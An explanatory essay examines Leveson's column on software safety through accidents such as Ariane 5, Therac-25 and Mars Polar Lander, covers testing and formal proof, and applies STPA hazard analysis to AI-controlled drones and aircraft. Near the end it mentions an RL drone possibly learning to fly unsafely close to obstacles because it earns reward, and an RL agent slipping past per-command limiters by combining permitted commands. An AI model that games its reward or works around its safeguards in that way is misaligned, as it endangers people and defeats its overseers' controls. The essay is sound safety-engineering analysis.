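# Leveson's "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?" and its extension to machine learning

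## The essay and its case that safety is a property of whole systems

*Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* is a four-page column by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2020. Leveson wrote it to correct several beliefs about software and safety that she considers common and dangerous. Most are based on the assumption that engineers can establish safety by examining the software. She argues that a program can hurt people only through whatever it controls, so engineers have to examine the whole system of program, machine, operators and surroundings.

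### The control loop

Leveson defines a loss as an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death or a destroyed spacecraft. The term also covers environmental damage, which Castor (2020) recorded alongside loss of life in notes on Leveson's keynote at a software engineering conference that year. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. If two aircraft are flying too close together, that is a hazard, and their collision is the loss. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to avoid the hazard, in this case a minimum distance between aircraft.

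Leveson explains the role of software with a standard feedback loop from control engineering. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues commands to keep a process within limits. An actuator, such as a motor or a hydraulic servo, carries out the commands, and a sensor sends back measurements. The controller uses these measurements to maintain a process model, which is its belief about the current state of the process. This belief may be a pilot's mental picture, built from instruments and training, or simply values stored by a program.

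According to Leveson, accidents most often happen when the process model is wrong. Her example is flight software whose model shows that an aircraft is stalling when it is not. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high, and the remedy is to push the nose down. The same command in normal flight near the ground can kill everyone on board. The rule in the program may be sound, and the processor may execute it perfectly. Nobody can find the error by reading the program alone, because the error is a mismatch between the model and the actual state of the aircraft.

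### Reused code, reliable guns

Leveson first disputes the belief that software itself can be unsafe. Software is an abstraction that cannot burn or explode, and it does damage only by sending commands to something that can. She points to the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on June 4, 1996, using guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reconstructed the sequence of events in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two identical inertial reference units, which measure orientation and motion, one active and one on standby. Both ran a routine that aligns the unit before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on earlier Arianes this allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown. Launch crews had used that feature once,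 in 1989. One of the routine's results depends on horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 builds up much more of that early in its flight than Ariane 4 did. The result became too large for the 16-bit integer the program tried to convert it to, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor on any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed a data cycle later, after 72 milliseconds. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke apart.

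Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one whose overflow caused the failure, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would prevent an overflow. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody checked this reasoning against the new flight path or tested the unit in a simulated Ariane 5 ascent. The Board thought such a test would have exposed the problem.

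The European Space Agency, in *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), quoted the Board's conclusion that the cause lay in "specification and design errors in the software". This is in some tension with Leveson's view, because an unprotected conversion is a weakness wherever the code runs, and a careful reader could find it in the code. But whether the weakness could destroy a rocket depended on the trajectory, which was nowhere in the code, so Leveson's claim holds in the sense that the danger came from the two combined.

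The second belief is that a reliable system is a safe one. Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what its requirements say it must do, for a given time and under given conditions. Leveson uses the example of a gun to show how this differs from safety. Firing a gun harms nobody in an empty desert but may kill someone in a crowded mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Her other example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting the land around it.

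The plant would count as unreliable if its requirements properly forbade the pollution, but most of her point would still hold. A reliability figure depends on the list of requirements behind it, and somebody has to get the safety constraints onto that list by other means. The Ariane units are hard to explain if reliability and safety are the same property. They shut down because their specification required it, and the Board described both as "still healthy" at the time. The designers had added the spare to raise reliability against random hardware faults, but it ran the same program and so stopped for the same reason.

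### Which component failed?

Leveson's third target is the practice of showing that a complex system is safe one component at a time. In *STPA Handbook*, a manual for their hazard analysis method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the assumptions behind this practice. Each component must operate independently and behave the same way alone as it does in the whole, there must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to study the interactions two at a time and add up the results. These assumptions hold for a machine's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. They often fail for safety once software connects the parts, because parts that each satisfy their requirements can still interact dangerously. Systems theorists call a property that depends on such interactions emergent.

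Much of the essay's argument is based on two accidents. In the first, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

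Leveson and Thomas ask which aircraft component failed, and it is hard to name one. The pilot followed the test plan, the missile flew, and the software made the substitution its designers had intended. The system lacked a constraint that a command for a dummy must never release a live weapon. In control-loop terms, the pilot's process model of the weapon system was wrong. The case illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence, since Leveson and Thomas give no date, place or investigation. A presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, repeats the story in nearly the same words and adds no details that would help verify it.

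The second accident involved thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. They are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until there is evidence that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe that evidence as weight on the wheels and wheel spin. In their account, the wheels hydroplaned on a very wet runway, the pilots could not activate the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill. They do not name the flight in the handbook, but the accident can be checked because Thomas identifies it in his slides as Lufthansa 2904, an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on September 14, 1993.

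The official account differs from that summary. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the crew had heard warnings of wind shear and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. A passing storm front gave them a strong tailwind. They landed banked to the right, so the right main gear touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

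The systems that slow an A320 had separate conditions:

| System | What had to be true before it would work |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main gears |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that cut lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes, primary mode | Wheel speed on both main gears above a computed threshold |

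Wheel speed therefore played no part in blocking the reversers, which needed only weight on the left gear to deploy. Hydroplaning may have helped to delay the spoilers and brakes, and it certainly lengthened the stop. The reversers deployed about five seconds after the crew selected them and ran until impact. The aircraft covered about 410 metres of runway during that delay. It left the far end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

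Again, no component had clearly failed. The landing logic matched its specification, and the engines and reversers worked. The tyres came closest to being faulty, since three of the four on the main gear had considerable wear, which the Commission listed among the possible causes of the hydroplaning. The official finding of probable cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces in *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, begins with "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew". The Commission faulted the pilots for overlooking the tailwind on their display, for not working out whether the runway was long enough at that speed, and for braking when they should have gone around.

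So a critic could answer that the human component failed. Leveson's approach is to ask why the crew acted as they did. The Commission's partial explanation was that the bounce of the right gear gave the pilots the false impression that both gears were on the runway. For nine seconds, the aircraft had landed according to their process model but was still airborne according to the software's reverser condition. It was actually partly down, a state the condition did not provide for. The accident therefore looks less like a lapse by one party and more like two controllers acting on different process models of the same aircraft. This does not clear the crew, who could have abandoned the landing.

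### The attack on accident probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of components. Leveson's main objection is that this estimate misses accidents that happen while every component works. She adds that analysts assume the failures are independent, and that they leave out software and human decisions because they have no failure rates for them.

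The independence assumption does the most damage to the arithmetic. Suppose each of two redundant units fails once in 10,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The general rule is

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

If both units run the same program, as they did on Ariane 5, and a fault in that program stops the first, the last term is close to 1. The joint probability is then close to 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times the first answer.

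Leveson and Thomas give another example, of lithium-ion aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Even a hundred aircraft flying around the clock would log only 33,600 hours in two weeks, and at the estimated rate the chance of two ventings in that time is about one in 180,000. The battery malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke.

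In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson compares official risk assessments with her own group's analyses to make a fuller case that assessors leave things out. The assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Redundancy protects against parts wearing out but not against a design error that both copies share, and rigorous coding does not help with a requirement that nobody wrote. The same assessment gave loss of external communications a relatively low likelihood, although a communication breakdown between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and F-15 pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. Leveson also describes a naval vessel whose official assessors disregarded her group's analysis, and which hit a nuclear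 submarine within two months of going into service. She is right to write only that the cause "sounds like" a scenario in that analysis and to call her evidence anecdotal.

The 2020 column uses its own example, a drone that had crashed five times although its estimated accident rate was 10⁻¹² per flight hour. Leveson translates this rate as one accident in hundreds of thousands of years, which understates her case, because 10¹² hours is roughly 114 million years of continuous flight.

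Five crashes are enough to reject that estimate. Even if these drones had flown a million hours in total, it would have implied only a millionth of a crash. But the example does not show that accident probabilities are worthless in general. If the number of flight hours is known, the five crashes give a rate that is a far better guide to the next thousand hours than the calculated estimate, at least while the design and the way people use it stay the same. Leveson argues in the 2019 article that they seldom do. One bad estimate also does not show how often such estimates are wrong, or whether this one failed because it left out causes, wrongly assumed that causes were independent, or both.

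Defenders of the method would say that Leveson describes it done badly. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the treatment of dependencies critical and sets out the rule for p(A and B) given above. Her models also include people. In one, the risk that an oil tanker loses propulsion depends on the quality of maintenance, which depends on the time and money that managers allow. Where there are no statistics, she uses Bayesian probabilities, which are degrees of belief based on all the available evidence, including expert judgement. Leveson describes putting figures on such factors as making them up "out of thin air".

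Leveson and Paté-Cornell disagree less than that exchange suggests. Leveson accepts that engineers can calculate the effect of redundancy on identified hardware failures. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to list failure scenarios as completely as knowledge allows before they calculate anything. A scenario that nobody lists, like the Ariane 5 trajectory in the old alignment routine, adds nothing to the calculated risk, however carefully the analyst handles dependencies. For a listed scenario, a probability estimate is most useful when there is a history of similar parts in similar use. For new software, it mainly reflects the experts' confidence. Leveson seems right about the assessments she examined, but too sweeping when she extends her criticism to the whole method.

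### Reception, and a mistake

The column soon drew responses. Jung (2020), in a post also titled *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, recommended it to colleagues in medical robotics while acknowledging that the title might sound "a bit bold" to them. The blogger egdaylight grouped Leveson's column with Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness" and the work of the software engineer Michael Jackson, and highlighted her statement that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

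Leveson rejected the idea of "building a software architecture and generating the requirements later", which she attributed to a National Academies report, *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007). The report's editors, Daniel Jackson, Lynette Millett and Martyn Thomas, replied in the June 2020 issue with a letter headed *Safety proposal points in same direction*. They wrote that they had proposed no such thing. They had called for safety requirements to shape the design from the start, so that engineers could make a reasoned argument for safety and make it more cheaply. They added that their report had already identified the misconceptions Leveson discussed and cited earlier sources for the arguments against them.

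Leveson reread the report and replied that she had been mistaken. She thought she had confused it with something else she read around that time, probably about Agile, a style of development in short cycles with little advance planning. She apologised and said she should have checked before the column appeared. Her error concerned other people's position, so it does not affect her account of the accidents or her reasoning about them. But the correction weakens any claim that her argument was new, since a National Academies committee had published much of the same case thirteen years earlier.

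## What testing, simulation and formal proof leave out

The fourth misconception in Leveson's column is that testing, simulation or formal verification can show software to be safe. She objects to each separately, but all three methods share a weakness. They compare the software with something people have written or built, such as a list of requirements or a simulated road, which may itself be wrong. A requirement is a statement of what a system or component must do, and engineers build and test the system or component against it.

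### More states than anyone can test

Leveson gives four reasons why nobody can test a realistic program exhaustively. The possible inputs include invalid values, values that arrive at the wrong time and, if the program stores anything about the past, every sequence of values. The internal states are just as numerous. Running every path through the code even once would take too long, and would still not prove the code correct. Finally, a program that controls something physical must work in different weather, temperatures and altitudes, so testers would have to vary those too.

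Leveson's example is TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. It has an estimated 10⁴⁰ possible states. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

Engineers can still learn a lot without visiting every state. They can draw test cases at random, in the proportions the system will meet in service, and estimate how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how far this can go. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, which gives

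p(no failure in the next m hours) = n / (n + m).

Testers therefore need at least as many failure-free hours as the period they want to vouch for. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must occur less than about once in 10⁹ hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century to accumulate that many hours.

Leveson's more serious objection is that software built to unsafe requirements can pass every test, however much time is available for testing, because tests check whether the software meets its requirements. People watching the whole machine at work may notice a danger that no requirement rules out, but Leveson replies that checking at a higher level only shifts the problem.

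### What a simulator contains

Simulation lets engineers test far more cases than they could on the road or in the air, but every case depends on their assumptions about the surroundings. Leveson observes that self-driving cars were tested in billions of simulated cases and still had accidents as soon as they reached real roads. She concludes that a simulation can show only that engineers have handled the things they thought of.

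A simulation can reveal unforeseen interactions among the elements its builders included, but not the effects of anything they left out. For example, simulating Ariane 5's real trajectory could have exposed the overflow even though nobody suspected the alignment routine.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it was about to land. Leveson gives the most likely explanation in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might overturn it. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Engineers knew that these sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, long before landing.

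The software was already reading the sensors by then, because its designers had started the readings early to keep the processor's workload steady. It recorded the false signal as a touchdown. At an altitude of 40 metres, it began to act on the sensor data and immediately shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second (80 kilometres per hour).

The software's process model had the value "landed" while the spacecraft was still in the air. Leveson attributes this to the requirements, which did not describe the false signals, so the programmers did not account for them. A simulator without those signals would have shown repeated successful landings.

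This account is uncertain because the lander sent no data during its descent. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown but could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* also notes that the sensor circuit had no electrical filtering, so the software was the main defence against a false signal.

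The kind of error is also open to dispute. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blamed the code. The board itself wrote that the programmers had not properly implemented software meant to ignore early touchdown signals. Leveson's paper gives this reading some support, since she reports that the requirements did call for protection against a premature touchdown signal. But that instruction was general, though correct, and the requirements did not describe the particular signals the legs would produce, which the programmers needed to know to carry it out.

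### Proofs about the wrong thing

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification. A proof covers every input and state within its scope, so in principle it can cover programs with far too many inputs and states to test. Leveson objects that a proof can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, one of the program and one of what it should do. No complete mathematical model exists of the aircraft, the weather or the pilot, so a proof cannot fully account for them. Engineers could have proved that the lander's program cut the engines whenever it had recorded a touchdown, and the spacecraft would still have crashed.

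People who sell formal verification accept much of this. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that a proof checker cannot settle whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. They give an example of each kind of mismatch.

Researchers asked the language model Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the algorithm behind Etcd. The description passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to the actual program. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

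In the second example, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became a formally valid but useless theorem.

Proofs also take much less effort than they did when Leveson wrote. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs share. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry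 Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for any input under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, compared with 41 digits for the number of TCAS states.

The limit Leveson identified still applies. Anyone can write the requirement "the program does not crash" without studying a hazard. A library proven to meet that requirement could read a drug dose correctly and still pass it to a pump attached to the wrong patient.

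But the work removed real dangers. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine, at which point the quality of the program's requirements no longer matters.

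Attempting a proof can also expose a hidden assumption. If engineers had tried to prove that the Ariane alignment routine could never overflow, they would have failed until they added an explicit assumption limiting horizontal velocity. Someone would still have had to compare that limit with the new trajectory, but the limit would have been on the list of things to check.

Leveson's case against relying on proof has support from Tony Hoare, a founder of formal methods who devised one of the standard ways to reason about programs. He told a workshop in 1996 that researchers had expected programmers to welcome formal methods as software grew larger and more critical. Programs had since outgrown what the methods could comfortably handle, he said, but failures nearly always came from poor requirements analysis or poor management. A 2023 column that followed up Leveson's essay quotes Hoare's conclusion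 that "the world just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" his research was meant to solve.

Hoare was talking about programs that fail in ordinary use, where a rare input may never occur. His remark is still good evidence about accidents, but it is a poor guide to sabotage because an attacker looks for that input. Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so a coding error that in 1996 would have stayed harmless for decades may now cause harm.

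### Have coding errors caused accidents?

Leveson writes that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none of them involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

Two losses in Leveson's earlier paper look like exceptions. Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low in September 1999 because a ground software file gave thruster data in English units. Thomas Young told Congress that the specification called for metric units (*Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). The requirement was correct, and the software violated it. In April 1999, a Titan rocket left a Milstar communications satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered one constant incorrectly. Nobody was hurt in either case, but both count as losses in Leveson's sense.

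The best-known fatal case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated it in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with electrons directly, or fire a much stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a hundred times the intended dose.

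In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a timing flaw made it miss a correction entered during that time. The screen showed the new setting, but the machine was not set up for it.

An accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte variable was not zero. It added one to the variable on every pass through a setup routine, but one byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment. A tester who repeated the right steps 100 times, each time at a random point in the cycle, would still have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault.

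These were coding errors by any ordinary standard. Leveson could answer that the requirements were incomplete, and Leveson and Turner did find very little written specification for the software. But she could call the requirements incomplete after any accident, because once investigators know what went wrong, they can always name a requirement that would have prevented it, such as checking the units, verifying the constants or not letting the counter return to zero. If no real system has ever had complete requirements, then no accident can have involved a faulty implementation of them. Leveson's claim would then be true only because nothing meets its condition, as with the theorem about 3ˣ = 5.

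To test the claim, investigators would have to take the requirements as they stood before the accident and check whether the code did what the programmers had been told, or had plainly intended, to make it do. By that test, Mars Climate Orbiter, Milstar and the two Therac-25 accidents all involved implementation errors. Mars Polar Lander is a mixed case. The Navy missile and the Warsaw landing still count as requirements failures, as does Ariane 5 in large part. It is reasonable to say that most such accidents come from flawed requirements, but not that none involve implementation errors.

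The Therac-25 accidents also support Leveson's broader view. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same timing flaw in its software, but its independent hardware safety circuits blocked the beam. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner argued that correcting one bug after another would not make such a machine safe. The accidents required both the coding errors and a design in which a single coding error could kill.

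Careful programming may explain much of the pattern that Leveson reports. Aviation and similar industries review and test their code for local mistakes. Rushby described the testing under DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, as "a local correctness check". If such checks remove most coding errors before an aircraft flies, the accidents that remain will come mainly from flawed requirements. The Therac-25 fits this explanation, since one programmer wrote its software with little documentation and little testing of the separate parts. Because the record may be a result of industries keeping to their coding standards, it is not good evidence that they could safely relax them.

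### Counting crashes

Crash records provide evidence that does not depend on requirements, because a crash counts whether or not the software did what its designers specified. Kusano and colleagues, most of them at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). The cars had covered that distance by January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. They had an estimated 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The uncertainty was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer, because such crashes are rare.

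Leveson's objections to testing do not invalidate this evidence, but it shows little about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the human rate in the United States at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At 10 per billion, human drivers would have only about 0.6 fatal accidents over 56.7 million miles, so driving that distance without a fatal accident would prove very little. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate than that would take about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that they are ten times better would take 3 billion, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand a hundredfold improvement or more.

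Companies also keep changing the software and the places where the cars operate, so a past crash rate may not last. And engineers cannot tell from a good average which rare event will cause the next injury. Moving after a collision may be harmless, or even sensible, unless somebody is under the car. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi run by another company, Cruise. The taxi then dragged the victim for several yards.

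### What has to come before the tests

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why regulators certify airliners even though nobody could test them for 115,000 years. Engineers first identify hazards and work out requirements that will prevent them. They must then show that the specification meets those requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby think the assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process, which is close to Leveson's position.

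This work changes what a test can establish. Suppose the work justifies 95% confidence that a system contains no faults. A system without faults will not fail however long it runs, so even before testing there is at least a 95% chance of a failure-free service life. Testing addresses the remaining 5% of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without failure can support confidence in about another 10n. If a new system needs to run for 100,000 hours across its first small fleet, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough. Failure-free operation in the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on, provided that conditions do not change.

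The weak point is the initial 95% confidence, which has to come from understanding how the system works. If the engineers have overlooked a hazard, that confidence is misplaced. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has also objected that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the early risk is low enough.

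They do not think engineers can understand a learned component that well, because its behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from written rules. They advise trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. For instance, a guard on a self-driving car could block any command that would bring the car too close to another vehicle. But the guard needs the other vehicle's position, and the systems that can recognise a vehicle are usually learned components themselves.

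## Hazard analysis step by step, on a machine-learned controller

In their 2023 column following up the essay, Leveson and Thomas asked how anyone could assure that an AI component implements its safety requirements, and left the question open. Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), helps engineers work out what the requirements should be by examining the commands that controllers issue, but showing that a learned component meets those requirements is a separate problem.

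### What training changes

Engineers can review conventional control software, such as the A320's landing logic, rule by rule, but a learned component has no written rules. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the component's specification is a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so safety depends on the component responding sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples.

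The component's process model is also hidden. A network may respond to something like "the aircraft has landed", but engineers cannot look up a variable with that name. The committee's report describes a program for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program can do well on test photographs if they have the same snowy backgrounds.

Error rates can also change even if the software stays the same. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so errors increase wherever the rare cases become common. This often happens when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on another hospital's patients.

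The committee compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion commonly expected of safety-critical systems. The figures are not directly comparable, since most misread images harm nobody, but the committee concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. It advises engineers to design systems that stay safe when a learned component is wrong. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can. To design such responses, engineers need to know which errors are dangerous, and they cannot learn this from an accuracy figure.

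### The four steps on a delivery drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained its neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The network uses the drone's position, motion and laser-measured distance to obstacles to control its flight.

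STPA begins with losses and hazards. Senczyszyn and colleagues listed four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. They identified three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Analysts then turn hazards into safety constraints. Here the drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it came closer, the system had to detect this and prevent a collision.

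In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller with its commands and feedback. For a delivery drone, the diagram would normally include the people who decide whether to launch it and the weather information they receive. Senczyszyn and colleagues could not break the network into separate controllers, so instead of drawing the diagram they divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance.

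The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Analysts examine each command in four ways:

| How the command could be unsafe | Unsafe control action for the drone |
|---|---|
| Not given | It takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle |
| Given | It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle |
| Given at the wrong time | It acts too late to avoid the obstacle safely |
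| Held for the wrong duration | It does not turn away strongly enough to keep a safe distance |

The last entry is about strength, not duration. More importantly, the network issues flight commands, not a command to "avoid the obstacle", and an observer judges afterwards whether those commands amounted to avoidance. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term.

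Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not be carried out. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), sorts these scenarios by where the control loop breaks. Suppose the drone is heading for a tree. The network may turn too little even though the sensor reports the tree correctly, or the sensor may miss a thin branch. The network may order the right turn, but the order may not reach the motors, or the motors may respond but a gust may overpower them. Each scenario calls for a different remedy, such as more training, another sensor, a better connection or a wind limit.

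### Successful flights that broke the safety constraint

To look for loss scenarios, Senczyszyn and colleagues started the drone on one side of an obstacle, with its target on the other, and varied the wind.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In the windless runs, the drone got past a single tree every time but came closer to it than 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that this caused no loss, but it was a hazard by their own definitions, so the drone broke its main safety constraint in the easiest conditions they tested. The success rate did not include that constraint, which is the confusion of reliability with safety that Leveson warned about.

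The success rate is also uncertain, because each reported set contained only 20 runs. If the drone fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.14, so a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%. If the 95% score at 4.5 metres per second means one failure in 20, the corresponding limit is about 22%.

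Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is "safe for deployment" in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that obstacles do not vary in size, a condition few forests would meet. When they replaced the single tree with a cluster of three, the success rate fell to 90% even without wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to evasive action of the wrong strength. That describes what the drone did, but a loss scenario should explain why. The network may have misestimated the distance to a tree, or it may have learned to pass close to trees because doing so earned more reward. They acknowledge that they can link failures to conditions such as wind but have only a limited understanding of the causes inside the network.

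Leveson's objection to testing also applies when experiments replace the control diagram, since the experiments cover only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. Drawing the diagram would have raised questions that no number of simulated flights could answer. A wind limit protects people only if someone measures the wind and keeps the drone on the ground when it is too strong, but the analysis does not assign that job to anyone. It also does not specify which part of the system should detect that the drone is too close to a tree and prevent a collision.

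As a remedy, Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed training the drone in stronger winds and penalising it for flying too close to obstacles, but they left the results for a later paper. The penalty may help, but the network could still learn to fly too close whenever a shortcut earns enough reward to outweigh it.

### Safeguards around the network

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) found with a real aircraft that the control diagram can still be useful when nobody understands the network. In July 2023, the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Before the flight, the test team assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and used STPA to ask whether the safeguards around it could cope.

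There were several safeguards. Limiters kept each of the agent's commands between a minimum and a maximum, an automatic cut-off disabled the agent if the aircraft flew outside set speeds or altitudes, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The analysis found three weaknesses:

- The limiters checked commands one at a time and kept no record of earlier ones. The agent could therefore combine permitted commands dangerously, or alternate them so that the aircraft swung further and further.
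- Testers could not easily change the limits that triggered the cut-off, so they could not test it without flying to the real limits.
- The remote pilot could see that "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the agent was in control.

The third weakness resembles the Warsaw accident, because it could leave the pilot with a wrong process model of who was flying. The team found all three without looking inside the network. But the design was already fixed, so for some of the problems they could only add test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

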